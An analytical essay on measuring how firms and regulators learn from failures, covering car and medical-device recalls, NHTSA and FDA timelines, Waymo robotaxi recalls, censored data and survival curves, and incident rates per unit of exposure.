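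When a make recalled more cars, owners reported fewer faults in its new cars the next year, including models that the recall hadn't covered. A one-standard-deviation increase in recalls was associated with 2.8 fewer faults per 100 cars that year and, the year after, with 6.7 fewer injuries per million cars sold (against an average of 70) and 0.4 fewer recalls (against an average of 7.3).

If these effects reflect learning, the learning is slow. An increase of one standard deviation means recalling extra cars equal to about four times the make's sales in the previous year. For a recall the size of one year's sales, the same estimates imply 0.7 fewer faults per 100 cars and one or two fewer injuries per million.

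Regression to the mean can't easily explain the results for injuries and later recalls, because the changes being compared have no year in common. It could more easily explain the result for faults, because if a bad year for recalls is also a bad year for faults, both will tend to fall afterwards. A new head of engineering may also have both ordered the big recall and improved the next models, in which case the firm learned nothing from the recall itself.

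The effect was larger in makes whose models shared more plants, platforms and engines, which agrees with what Kretschmer and Glauber found. It was also larger in brands that consumers already considered poor. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that a good reputation protects a firm from the consequences of a recall and so reduces its motive to improve.

The airline study also holds up fairly well. Bennett and Snyder list it among studies with a design similar to the one they criticise, but its main estimates use a three-year window, which is close to the remedy they propose. The findings about which failures lead to more learning are harder to judge. The bias would cancel out in a comparison of voluntary and involuntary recalls if it inflated both effects equally, but it might not if one kind is more frequent than the other. Haunschild and Rhee's finding is therefore less secure than the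 car and airline results, as is the contrast between design and process faults.

There is decent evidence that some firms learn something from their failures, but no trustworthy estimate of how fast they learn, and certainly none that would carry over from cars to AI systems.

### Is a recall a failure or a good response?

Most of this research treats recalls as failures, so firms with fewer recalls are considered better. Bates, Oliver and colleagues (2004), in *Motor vehicle recalls*, suggest using recall rates to indicate how well carmakers design and build their cars. They found that European and American producers had nearly three times the recall rate of East Asian ones, but allow that companies may differ in how readily they issue recalls.

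A recall requires both a defect and a decision to act on it, so a firm can reduce its recalls by having fewer defects or by acknowledging fewer of them. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, studied 22 carmakers month by month from 2009 to 2020 and found that the volume of news coverage affected their voluntary recalls. News coverage doesn't change how many cars already have defects, so some of the variation in voluntary recalls must come from managers' choices.

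The number of defects can also change for reasons unrelated to learning. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* links four additional options on a car to two additional recalls, and production in a plant running above full capacity to more than eight additional recalls. A carmaker that loses customers and cuts its product range may therefore see its recall rate fall, which would look like learning on a learning curve.

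Data on owners' complaints and injuries are especially useful because they measure outcomes that the firm doesn't control, which avoids much of this trouble. For AI systems, the closest equivalents would be failures that users or outside testers report. If recalls are the only available measure, a sudden increase in them may be the first sign that a firm has started to take its defects seriously.

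### Voluntary and mandated recalls

Haunschild and Rhee's result seems to support leaving firms alone. One plausible theory is that people analyse a problem more thoroughly when they choose to deal with it and become defensive when forced to. A rival theory is that organisations are inert and need outside pressure to change. The evidence from carmakers fits the first theory better.

Part of the result may come from the way they measured learning. A firm that gets into the habit of recalling cars early will have fewer involuntary recalls even if its cars have as many defects as before, because the regulator has fewer recalls to force. The habit gets drivers their repairs sooner, but it isn't the same as building safer cars. One could test this by checking whether voluntary recalls also lead to fewer injuries than involuntary ones. The main estimates by Kalaignanam and colleagues can't be used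 for this test because they combine both kinds.

The firms also differ. A carmaker that finds and reports its own defects probably has better engineers, or more cautious lawyers, than one that holds out until investigators intervene, so it might have learned more from any recall, including a forced one.

Even if firms learn more from voluntary recalls than from mandated ones, that wouldn't by itself justify ending mandates. In a hypothetical example, a firm cuts its later failures by 10 percent after a voluntary recall and by 4 percent after a mandated one. Ending mandates would raise the 4 percent reduction to 10 percent only if reluctant firms then recalled their cars voluntarily. If they did nothing, the 4 percent reduction would be lost and the defective cars would stay on the road unrepaired.

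The recalls classed as voluntary may also not have been fully voluntary. Even a firm that recalls its cars before hearing from NHTSA knows that the agency could compel it to. Haunschild and Rhee's data come entirely from a country where that power existed, so they can't show what carmakers would do without it.

Regulators should probably encourage firms to come forward early, and could do so by treating those that do more lightly. Firms seem to learn less from forced recalls because they analyze the defect less deeply, so a regulator that has to force a recall could also require the firm to explain why the defect arose and where else it might occur.

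### Why regulators have no learning curve

Nobody appears to have published a comparable curve for a regulator. One obstacle is choosing a measure of failure to plot. A regulator fails when it misses a dangerous defect or catches it late, and nobody can count the defects that everyone has missed. The number of recalls is not a usable substitute, because it also rises when the cars get worse.

Experience, on the horizontal axis, is no easier to define. A regulator's experience might consist of the complaints it has read, the investigations it has opened or the accidents that happened under its oversight, and each would give a different curve. Old institutions also double their experience slowly. An agency that had opened investigations at a steady pace for fifty years would need another fifty to double its total. With a learning rate of 20 percent, it would now be improving by about 0.6 percent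 a year, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of changes in budgets, laws and the cars themselves.

There are also too few regulators to compare. Haunschild and Sullivan studied about 300 airlines, which flew under the same rules and reported accidents in the same way. The United States has one national vehicle safety regulator. Other countries have their own, but their powers and the cars they regulate differ, so it would be hard to tell whether an agency was slow to learn or had a weak statute.

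Studying individual cases may be more promising. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) presents a data set on what leads NHTSA to open defect investigations, how it conducts them and how they end. Researchers could use it to test whether investigations end in a recall more often when NHTSA has already investigated the same type of defect. But a rise could mean either that investigators had become better at spotting real defects or that they had started to choose easier cases.

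## Time from incident to remedy

Time to remedy avoids most of the statistical problems with learning curves because it needs only two dates, but the result depends heavily on which dates are used. In 2022 the manufacturer of the silicone breathing tube issued its safety notice two days after the FDA wrote to health care providers about the tube. But the firm received its first complaint about the tube in March 2020, according to GAO, and counting from then, it took at least 21 months to issue the notice.

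### Six intervals

It helps to split the time from incident to remedy into parts, because a single total combines the time taken by people who have little to do with each other.

| Interval | It ends when | Whose speed it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to detection | The firm or the regulator recognises a problem | The firm's monitoring, the users who report faults, and the regulator's screening of complaints |
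| Detection to decision | The firm decides to recall, or the regulator orders it to | The firm's managers, and the regulator's investigators if the firm resists |
| Decision to interim remedy | A restriction on use takes effect | The firm's operations staff |
| Decision to remedy | The repair is available, or installed | Engineers and parts suppliers, then owners |
| Remedy to verification | Someone checks that the failures have stopped | The regulator and the firm |
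| Verification to closure | The regulator closes the file | The regulator's administrative staff |

The first four intervals determine how long people remain exposed to a known kind of danger. Slow closure is mostly a nuisance if the repair works, but slow verification is a serious problem if the repair fails, because people believe the danger has passed.

The steps don't always come in this order. Waymo finished updating its software for stopped school buses on 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The company filed that report after the update, so its time to remedy would be negative if measured from the filing.

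Verifying a repair also takes a minimum amount of time that regulators cannot shorten. Suppose a fault causes an average of one incident per million miles. A fleet that still has the fault would have about a 5 percent chance of driving 3 million miles without an incident, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. To be 95 percent sure that the repair worked, a regulator or firm must wait until the fleet has driven that far without an incident, unless it can reproduce the fault in a test.

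### Cases that have not ended

Some cases are still open when a researcher collects the data. Statisticians call these cases censored, because the researcher knows how long each has lasted so far but not how long it will last in total.

Suppose a regulator is tracking six recalls. Three received a remedy after 2, 4 and 8 months, and the other three still have none after 3, 6 and 10 months. Averaging only the finished cases gives 4.7 months, which is too low because slow cases are less likely to have finished. Averaging all six gives 5.5 months, which is also too low because the three unfinished cases will take longer than the time counted so far.

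A survival curve uses the open cases without pretending that they have ended. It plots the share of cases still waiting after each length of time, and the usual way to estimate it is the Kaplan–Meier method:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · …

There is one factor for each time, up to t, at which a case ended. In each factor, d is the number of cases that ended at that time and n is the number still under observation just before. In the example:

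1. At 2 months, one of six cases ends, so 5/6 of the cases, or 83 percent, are still waiting.
2. At 4 months, four cases remain under observation, because the one aged 3 months has dropped out. One of the four ends, which leaves 83 × 3/4, or about 63 percent.
3. At 8 months, two remain and one ends, which leaves about 31 percent.

The curve first falls below one half at 8 months, so the estimated median wait is 8 months. The median of the finished cases alone was 4 months. Six cases are too few to make either number reliable, but the gap shows how large the error from counting only finished cases can be when many are still open.

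The method assumes that an open case of a given age has the same chance of later being remedied as other cases that reached that age. This is reasonable when cases are open only because they began recently, but it fails if recent cases are harder or easier to remedy than older ones.

### How long NHTSA's investigations take

The best figures on NHTSA's investigators come from the Inspector General's 2023 audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process*. The auditors randomly sampled 27 of the 69 investigations that ODI, the agency's defects office, opened in 2018 and 2019. They also selected eight of the 31 from 2021 by judgment, choosing ones that began early in the year. ODI's targets were 120 days for preliminary evaluations and recall queries and 365 days for engineering analyses. Regulations require an answer to petitions from the public within 120 days.

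| Type of investigation | Target (days) | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Defect petition | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 | 488 | none in the sample |

ODI appears to have halved the length of its preliminary evaluations and shortened its engineering analyses by more than two-thirds. It adopted new procedures in 2020, but these may not explain the apparent reductions.

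Censoring could produce much of this improvement by itself. Eleven of the 27 older cases and four of the eight newer ones were still open when the auditors did their analysis. When the audit ended in March 2023, a case from January 2018 could have been open for more than five years, but one from January 2021 could have been open for at most 819 days. The newer sample therefore could not have averaged 1,001 days, however slowly ODI worked. Both averages are too low, whether the auditors left out the open cases or counted their days so far.

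The single engineering analysis from 2021, for example, must be the one case in that sample counted as meeting its target, because its 307 days were under the 365-day limit and the other seven cases missed theirs. But the audit's case summaries give an outcome for only four of the eight investigations, and the engineering analysis isn't among them. It was probably still open at 307 days, in which case it could still have missed the target.

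Censoring distorts a comparison much less at a fixed cut-off, because every case has either ended by then or not. In the older sample, 26 of 27 cases missed their targets, and in the newer one, all seven cases with a 120-day limit missed it. Eight hand-picked cases can't rule out a modest improvement, but there is no good evidence of one here.

ODI's staff in the relevant divisions grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of investigations it opened barely changed. It opened 18 preliminary evaluations and 5 engineering analyses a year from 2015 to 2017, and 17 and 4 a year from 2018 to 2021. This suggests poor performance but doesn't prove it, because much of the office's work is getting manufacturers to recall vehicles before it opens an investigation.

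Staff blamed the delays on a large volume of correspondence, slow approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time. They also said managers needed time to word petition denials tactfully. One person who petitioned in April 2018 waited 695 days for a denial.

The durations also leave out whatever happened before an investigation opened. The auditors looked at ten potential defects that ODI had given its highest priority scores. More than eight months later, ODI was still reviewing five of them and had not opened an investigation, and three of the five had the worst rating for risk. These potential defects were 771 days old on average. In another case, ODI declined to open an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the matter.

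### NHTSA's reply

NHTSA answered that the auditors had misunderstood what an open investigation means. The agency said it presses for a repair from the first informal contact and sometimes keeps an investigation open after a recall to monitor the manufacturer or check the remedy. It had revised its targets but rejected standard timelines for every investigation because cases differ so much in complexity.

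The audit's case list partly supports this. Three of the preliminary evaluations from 2021 ended with a recall, and the recall numbers show that the manufacturers filed all three in the same year. Drivers could therefore have received a recall notice well before ODI closed the file. In such cases, the length of the investigation reflects the regulator's paperwork and is a poor measure of how long the danger lasted.

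Other cases fit the reply less well. In 2019 ODI opened a recall query into General Motors pickup trucks that could lose power steering while moving. It closed the query because of a new recall, which didn't come until 2021. A slow answer about whether an earlier repair was adequate leaves people driving with a repair that may not work. The reply also doesn't explain why high-priority defects waited so long for an investigation to begin.

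Newer figures on the length of investigations are hard to find. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists no audit of NHTSA between October 2025 and March 2026. *Open for Business*, by the law firm Sidley, counts 28 investigations that ODI opened from mid-March through November 2025, up from 21 in the same months of 2024. ODI was therefore busier, but these counts don't measure how long its investigations took.

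### How long vehicle owners wait for a remedy

There are better recent data on a later interval, from the recall filing to the remedy. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) covers vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025:

| Time from filing to remedy | Recalls | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 months | 3,587 (79%) | 78 million (53%) |
| 2 to 6 months | 697 (15%) | 39 million (26%) |
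| 6 to 12 months | 211 (5%) | 25 million (17%) |
| More than a year | 41 (1%) | 6 million (4%) |

NHTSA's headline figure is that nearly 80 percent of recalls have a final remedy within 60 days. But the typical recall is small and large ones take longer, so almost half of the recalled vehicles waited more than two months. The share of vehicles is the better guide to risk on the road, though someone judging the industry's administration might prefer the share of recalls.

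Censoring also affects these figures, but only slightly. The table covers 4,536 recalls, while NHTSA's yearly totals for the same period add up to 4,654. Many of the missing 118 probably still had no remedy. Even if all 118 took longer than two months, the share remedied within that time would fall only from 79 to 77 percent.

NHTSA also gives averages by manufacturer for the slow recalls, which took more than 60 days. They range from 126 days at Hyundai to 299 at Nissan. Ford had by far the most slow recalls, with 110 averaging 174 days. These averages exclude faster recalls, so they can't be used to rank firms by overall speed. A supplier may also be responsible for the delay, since a remedy often has to wait for parts.

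NHTSA's averages by manufacturer measure the time until the firm mails owners notice that the repair is ready, but a car may never receive that repair. The average completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that were repaired, was 61.5 percent for recalls from 2021 and 73.4 percent for those from 2024. The rise may be partly artificial, because NHTSA includes a recall only after five quarters of reports, unless it has already reached 100 percent completion. Among the most recent recalls, those completed quickly therefore enter the average first.

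Waymo's recalls don't appear in the table because it covers only whole vehicles, and Waymo recalls its driving system, which NHTSA classes as equipment. The official figures on time to remedy therefore leave out the automotive recalls that matter most for AI.

### The flooded-road recall

The dates for Waymo's recall over flooded roads are unusually complete. Most come from the company's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

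- 20 April 2026: An empty Waymo car met deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water, slowed down and drove on.
- The same day: Waymo changed its maps and weather rules for all 3,791 vehicles, to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.
- 24 April: Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.
- Early May: Waymo filed the recall, with the final remedy still in development.

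The flood had swept the car away in San Antonio (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo also suspended its service there for weeks.

Time to remedy is therefore zero days if the restriction counts as the remedy. If the remedy means software that handles flooded roads correctly, the time is unknown and the case is censored, because the filing gives no end date. NHTSA (2026) distinguished the two in its acknowledgement, which records an interim update for every vehicle and a remedy "currently under development". A database with a single "date fixed" column would lose this distinction.

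A fast interim remedy can also be incomplete. On 20 May, a month after the first incident, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta, and the next day the company paused service in five cities. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* blamed a failed software patch, but the recall filing describes only restrictions on where and when the cars could drive. Waymo said in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. Restrictions that rely on forecasts can't help when the forecast is late, but a car that recognises deep water could still stop.

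In November, several Waymo cars stalled when streets flooded in San Francisco, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). This is weaker evidence about the recall because stopping at deep water, though it may block traffic, is closer to what the recall was meant to achieve than driving in.

Waymo could act within a day because it owns every car with the defect and can change where they drive from a central office. A conventional carmaker can at most advise its customers not to drive. Waymo's speed reflects this arrangement at least as much as any skill at learning. The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so the defect may have gone unfixed for four years before the flood in San Antonio exposed it.

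Waymo's construction-zone recall in June followed the same pattern. The company restricted freeway driving at once, and NHTSA described the software remedy as still under development. When firms can restrict use this easily, the interim remedy may remove most of the pressure to finish the final one. The second interval is therefore worth tracking separately, even though the public is safer in the meantime.

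### How long medical device recalls stay open

GAO measured how long device recalls take once they begin. Of the 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 62 percent were still ongoing at the time of its review, and the FDA had terminated 1,408. The table gives average durations for the terminated recalls in business days (about 250 a year). The time to completion is GAO's average for the whole recall minus its average for the last stage.

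| Recall class | Terminated, of all recalls begun | Start to completion | Completion to termination | Start to termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (most dangerous) | 98 of 350 | about 369 | 263 | 632 |
| II | 1,252 of 3,468 | about 210 | 269 | 479 |
| III | 58 of 116 | about 148 | 248 | 396 |

In class I recalls, manufacturers took about a year and a half to remove or correct the devices, and the FDA then took about another year to confirm that the recall was complete. In classes II and III, the FDA's confirmation took longer than the recall work. An analyst who used only the total time would attribute the FDA's part of the delay to manufacturers.

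The FDA's policy is to terminate a recall within three months of its completion. GAO counted this as 90 business days, which is over four calendar months, and 74 percent of recalls still took longer to terminate. An earlier GAO report put the share at 51 percent for recalls from 2005 to 2009. The two reports may have counted days differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. FDA officials told GAO that they lack staff and had put termination on the "back burner" to concentrate on the start of the process and on class I recalls.

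Putting warnings ahead of paperwork is probably right, because a delayed warning is more dangerous. Industry representatives said, however, that patients might avoid a useful device when late paperwork makes its recall appear to be still open. The same shortage has a more serious effect on verification. Officials said they often skip the in-person checks that would show whether a manufacturer has completed its recall, as it claims.

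All these averages are censored because they cover only terminated recalls. The longest class II recall in the data took 1,242 business days, or about five years. Any slower recall was presumably still open and so excluded. Class I is the worst affected, with 72 percent of its recalls missing from the average.

Censoring matters much less for the time from the start of a recall to its classification, because that interval is short. The FDA has become faster at this step. The average fell from 45 business days in 2020 to 32 in 2024 for class I recalls, and from a peak of 81 in 2021 to 33 for class III. In November 2024 the FDA also began to publish early alerts for some potentially dangerous recalls without waiting for the classification. In GAO's example, the alert came three business days after the manufacturer started the recall. The agency therefore seems to have become faster at warning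 people but slower at closing recalls, and a single measure of its speed would hide one of these trends.

### Recalls of AI devices

GAO's figures don't separate out devices that use AI. The main source on those is *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), which matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Nearly all had reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, under which a manufacturer must show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but doesn't have to run new trials on patients.

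Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled at least once. There were 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a recall with a device as one event. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of them. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

About 43 percent of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The recent clearance of many AI devices may explain part of the difference. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* describes yearly growth in the number of authorised products, and a device cleared last year can only have had an early recall. The comparison figure comes from devices the FDA reviewed between 2008 and 2017, which have had more time to accumulate late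 recalls.

The survival curve deals with this problem. Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4 percent of devices have a recall within one year, 6.5 percent within three years and 8.2 percent within five. Among devices not yet recalled, the risk falls from 3.4 percent in the first year to about 1.6 percent a year over the next two years and about 0.9 percent a year over the two after that. Recalls are therefore concentrated in the first year even after allowing for censoring. The five-year estimate is higher than the raw 6.3 percent because many devices had not been on sale that long.

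Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. Their data exclude software updates not labelled as recalls.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), models the time to recall directly. It followed 903 AI devices from FDA authorization until recall or 31 August 2024, treating devices not recalled by then as censored. Manufacturers recalled 43 devices, with a median time to recall of 458 days; the middle half fell between 263 and 1,092 days. The median is easy to misread because it covers only the recalled devices, and more than 95 percent of the 903 had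 not been recalled.

Their model gives the probability of a recall by time t as

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^α · e^η)

Here η adds up the effects of a device's characteristics, λ sets the time scale, and α determines whether the hazard rises or falls as the device ages. The hazard is the rate of recall at a given age among devices not yet recalled. A hazard ratio of 2 for a characteristic means that devices with it have twice the hazard at every age.

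| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware, against software alone | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
| Safety notice in Europe only, against no report in either database | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported problems with how people used the device | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| Information on clinical studies missing, against study reported | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

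The intervals are wide because the model has more than 30 candidate variables and only 43 recalls. Ren and colleagues counted a factor as raising the risk if its ratio had at least an 80 percent probability of exceeding 1, a looser standard than usual. Their main conclusion, that missing clinical information goes with a higher risk of recall, depends on that standard. The difference was much larger before adjustment, when 7.2 percent of devices with missing information had a recall, compared with 2.6 percent of those with a reported study. Most of that gap seems to reflect other differences between the devices.

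Another weakness of the ratios for reported problems is that the model records whether anyone had reported a problem by August 2024, not whether the report came before the recall. A European safety notice announces a manufacturer's corrective action, so in some cases it may be the European version of the same recall. A link between the notice and the recall would then be unsurprising, and it would be risky to use such notices to predict recalls without first checking the order of events.

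The two studies also seem to disagree on how the risk of recall changes with a device's age, though both can be right. In the model, the estimated probability of recall for a typical device without a clinical study rises from 0.42 percent at 30 days to 4.91 percent at 365, almost in proportion to time, so the hazard is nearly constant. In the survival curve, the hazard falls after the first year. If some devices are much worse than others, the bad ones tend to be recalled first, and those left are safer on average even though no device has improved. A falling recall rate across a market may therefore reflect selection rather than learning.

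The studies leave out much of the current market. Ren and colleagues took their recall data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, and both data sets stop in 2024. The number of cleared AI devices had reached 1,357 by 2026, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. One study found 60 recalled devices, while the other had found 43 only three months earlier. New recalls are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so differences in how the studies matched recalls to devices probably contributed too.

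### Bad device or quick detection?

The timing of a recall is as ambiguous as the number of recalls, because an early recall could mean a poor device or a firm that found the fault quickly. Suppose two firms sell scan-reading software with the same defect. One follows up hospitals' complaints and recalls its product after three months, while the other ignores them for four years. The first firm has the worse record in a study of time from clearance to recall, although its patients were at risk for a much shorter time.

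The time from clearance to recall includes the wait for the first failure, the time until somebody notices it, and the time until the firm decides to act. As a firm improves, its devices take longer to fail but it notices failures and acts on them sooner, so the total can rise or fall.

How much a device is used also affects how soon its faults are found. A rare error will show up much sooner in software that reads 10,000 scans a day than in software that reads 10. Public companies probably sell to more hospitals, and they may have larger departments for handling complaints. Either could contribute to their higher odds of recall, even without pressure from investors. The finding on clinical validation is harder to explain this way, since it isn't obvious why firms that skip trials would notice faults sooner. On balance, it suggests that some early recalls involve devices that should have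 had more testing.

Researchers could separate the explanations by adding the date of the first relevant complaint. A short time from clearance to complaint, adjusted for the amount of use, would suggest a poor device, while a short time from complaint to recall would suggest an attentive firm. MAUDE contains dated reports, but manufacturers don't always file them, and those that don't would appear to respond faster than they did.

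### Comparing the two agencies

Engineering analyses at NHTSA averaged 1,001 days, and class I recalls at the FDA averaged 632 business days, or about 920 calendar days. These figures don't show that the FDA is faster, because they cover different and roughly successive stages. NHTSA's period starts when investigators take up a suspected defect and often ends once there is a recall, while the FDA's starts with the recall.

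NHTSA's time from filing to remedy and the FDA's time from start to completion are the closest match, but they have different end points. NHTSA's measure ends when owners can get a repair, and the FDA's ends when the manufacturer has collected or corrected every device it reasonably can. Under the FDA's standard, a vehicle recall with a quarter of its cars unrepaired might stay open for years.

Comparing each agency with its own targets is safer, and both miss them in most cases. This still doesn't show which agency is slower, because each chose its own targets and NHTSA has since revised some. Each agency's figures can also show a trend over time if the analyst uses a fixed cut-off or a survival curve. These methods give reasonable evidence that the FDA has become slower at closing recalls and quicker at classifying them, but no good evidence of a change at NHTSA.

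A fair comparison would need the same three dates for every recall: when the firm first received a report of the fault, when a restriction or warning took effect, and when half of the products in use had been repaired. Waymo's filing on flooded roads includes the first two. For conventional cars, manufacturers' completion reports to NHTSA can supply the third. The FDA asks device manufacturers for similar reports, with counts of the products returned, but its officials told GAO that they often have no time to review them.

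## Repeat incidents and the exposure behind them

A fast remedy is of little use if the failures continue, and a list of dates can't show whether they stopped. The most direct check is to count repeat incidents, which are incidents of the same kind as an earlier one that happen after the firm or the regulator has said the earlier one was corrected. Most of Waymo's repeat events hurt nobody, which makes them near misses in the OECD's sense. Regulators and the press call them incidents, but the calculation is the same either way.

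### How alike two incidents must be

The number of repeats depends on how broadly one defines "the same kind" of incident, and Waymo and NHTSA defined it differently for school buses. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA described a narrow defect in which a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles. After a change in how the software predicted other road users' behavior, it sometimes classified the car as being in the bus's way.

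NHTSA's category was broader than Waymo's description. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked about every case in which a car passed a bus with its stop arm out, and about passes while a bus was preparing to load passengers or finishing. A pass in which the car did not detect the stop arm would therefore count as a repeat under NHTSA's category but not under Waymo's description.

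| What counts as the same kind | What the category takes in |
|---|---|
| The car sets off again because it thinks it is blocking the bus | The defect that Waymo recalled |
| The car passes a stopped school bus for any reason | Also cars that misread or failed to see the bus |
| The car disobeys any temporary traffic control | Also closed freeway lanes and police hand signals |

Counting repeats in the narrow category tests whether the patch did what the engineers intended, while the middle category is closer to what parents care about. If a category is narrow enough, no incident counts as a repeat, because no two are identical, and if it is broad enough, any firm that has two incidents counts as having failed to learn. The middle category is usually the best for measuring institutional learning, since a lesson should reach beyond the exact case, but nobody would expect an engineer who fixed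 the school-bus fault to have also fixed faults involving freeway closures.

An analyst should choose the category before counting, and ideally publish one count for a broad category and another for a narrow one. The narrow count usually comes later because someone has to work out the cause of each incident first.

### Rates and denominators

A firm that uses its product more will have more incidents even if the product hasn't changed. The usual correction is to divide by exposure:

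incident rate = number of incidents / exposure

Suppose a robotaxi firm has 10 incidents in a year with 700 vehicles and 20 incidents in a later year with 4,000. The count has doubled, but the rate per thousand vehicles has fallen 65 percent, from 14.3 to 5. If each car drives half as far in the later year, the rate per mile has fallen by just 30 percent.

Waymo's exposure is hard to measure precisely. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened its first school-bus investigation, puts the fleet at an estimated 2,000 vehicles in October 2025. Waymo's recall two months later covered 3,067, and its flood recall the next spring covered 3,791, according to its report to NHTSA. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figure as 4,488 by November 2026. The fleet therefore grew by a factor of 2.2 or 1.5 in about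 a year, depending on whether one starts from the October estimate or the December recall.

Mileage figures have similar problems. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that October. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) gives the company's total as more than 170 million. At two million miles a week, the total would have been about 195 million when the article appeared, so the published figure was probably a few months old. Using it unadjusted would overstate incidents per mile.

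Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls autonomous vehicles the one field of AI where this problem largely doesn't exist, because regulators can count miles. That is fair for crashes in general but less so for a particular fault. A robotaxi driving at two in the morning in July encounters no school buses, so its miles don't measure how it behaves around them. The better denominator is the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, and NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every vehicle.

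Incidents per mile driven are better for judging the total risk to the public, while incidents per encounter with the situation that caused the failure are better for judging a remedy. When Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, its entries into closed freeway lanes fall to zero per mile driven, and the public is safer. The rate per closed lane encountered doesn't change, because the software is the same. A firm can also lower its rate per mile by adding easy miles.

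Medicine has no agreed unit of exposure. Santoro lists three candidates, which are each output of the model, each clinical decision the model informs, and each patient encounter in which it is active. Suppose a hospital's software makes 10 harmful errors in 10,000 outputs on 1,000 patients. After an update, it makes 12 harmful errors in 20,000 outputs on another 1,000 patients. The error rate has fallen by 40 percent per output but risen by 20 percent per patient. The manufacturer would prefer the per-output rate, but patients are right to care more about the per-patient rate, unless the extra outputs also prevented harm.

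### How attention changes the count

NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a media report about a single Waymo car in Atlanta. Investigators thought, correctly, that earlier incidents were likely, given how far the cars had driven. The Austin school district later documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) puts Austin's count at 20 by January.

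Other counts are smaller. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA listed eight citations from the Austin district when it opened its recall query. None of these figures is the number of times a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus, because some count violations that a school district saw, some count tickets, and Waymo's figure includes only tickets that it traced to one cause.

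Publicity can make an effective remedy look like a failure. Suppose the true number of incidents halves from 100 to 50, but people report 60 percent of them instead of 20 percent because the problem is now in the news. The reported number rises from 20 to 30. A new rule that extends reporting to less serious incidents has the same effect. Once attention fades, a fault can seem to disappear because people have stopped looking for it.

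One partial solution is to follow only incidents that people would have reported under either regime, such as crashes with serious injuries, but these are rare. The operator's own logs are better. Waymo found what it later identified as the first event of this kind through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a ticket for it. A company that records every encounter with a school bus doesn't need to rely on witnesses, although outsiders then have to trust the company's records.

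### Testing whether a rate has really fallen

Even with perfect reporting, a lower count may be luck. Suppose a fleet drives equally far before and after a fix and has 12 incidents before and 5 after. If the fix did nothing, each of the 17 incidents was equally likely to fall in either period, like a coin toss. The chance that five or fewer would fall in the later period is

p = [C(17,0) + C(17,1) + … + C(17,5)] / 2^17 = 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.07

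where C(17, k) is the number of ways to pick k incidents out of 17. This is a one-sided test, because it counts only results that look like improvement. A fall of more than half therefore misses the usual 5 percent cut-off, though 12 before and 4 after would meet it, with p at about 0.04.

A firm that had only four incidents before a fix can't pass this test over an equal period afterwards, even if it has no more incidents, because if the fix did nothing, all four would still fall before it by chance one time in 16. The firm may well have fixed the problem, but it needs more exposure to show that.

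When exposure differs, the coin is no longer fair. If a share q of all the exposure came after the fix, and the fix did nothing, each of the n incidents had a chance q of falling in the later period. The probability of seeing x or fewer there is

p = Σ C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k), summed from k = 0 to x

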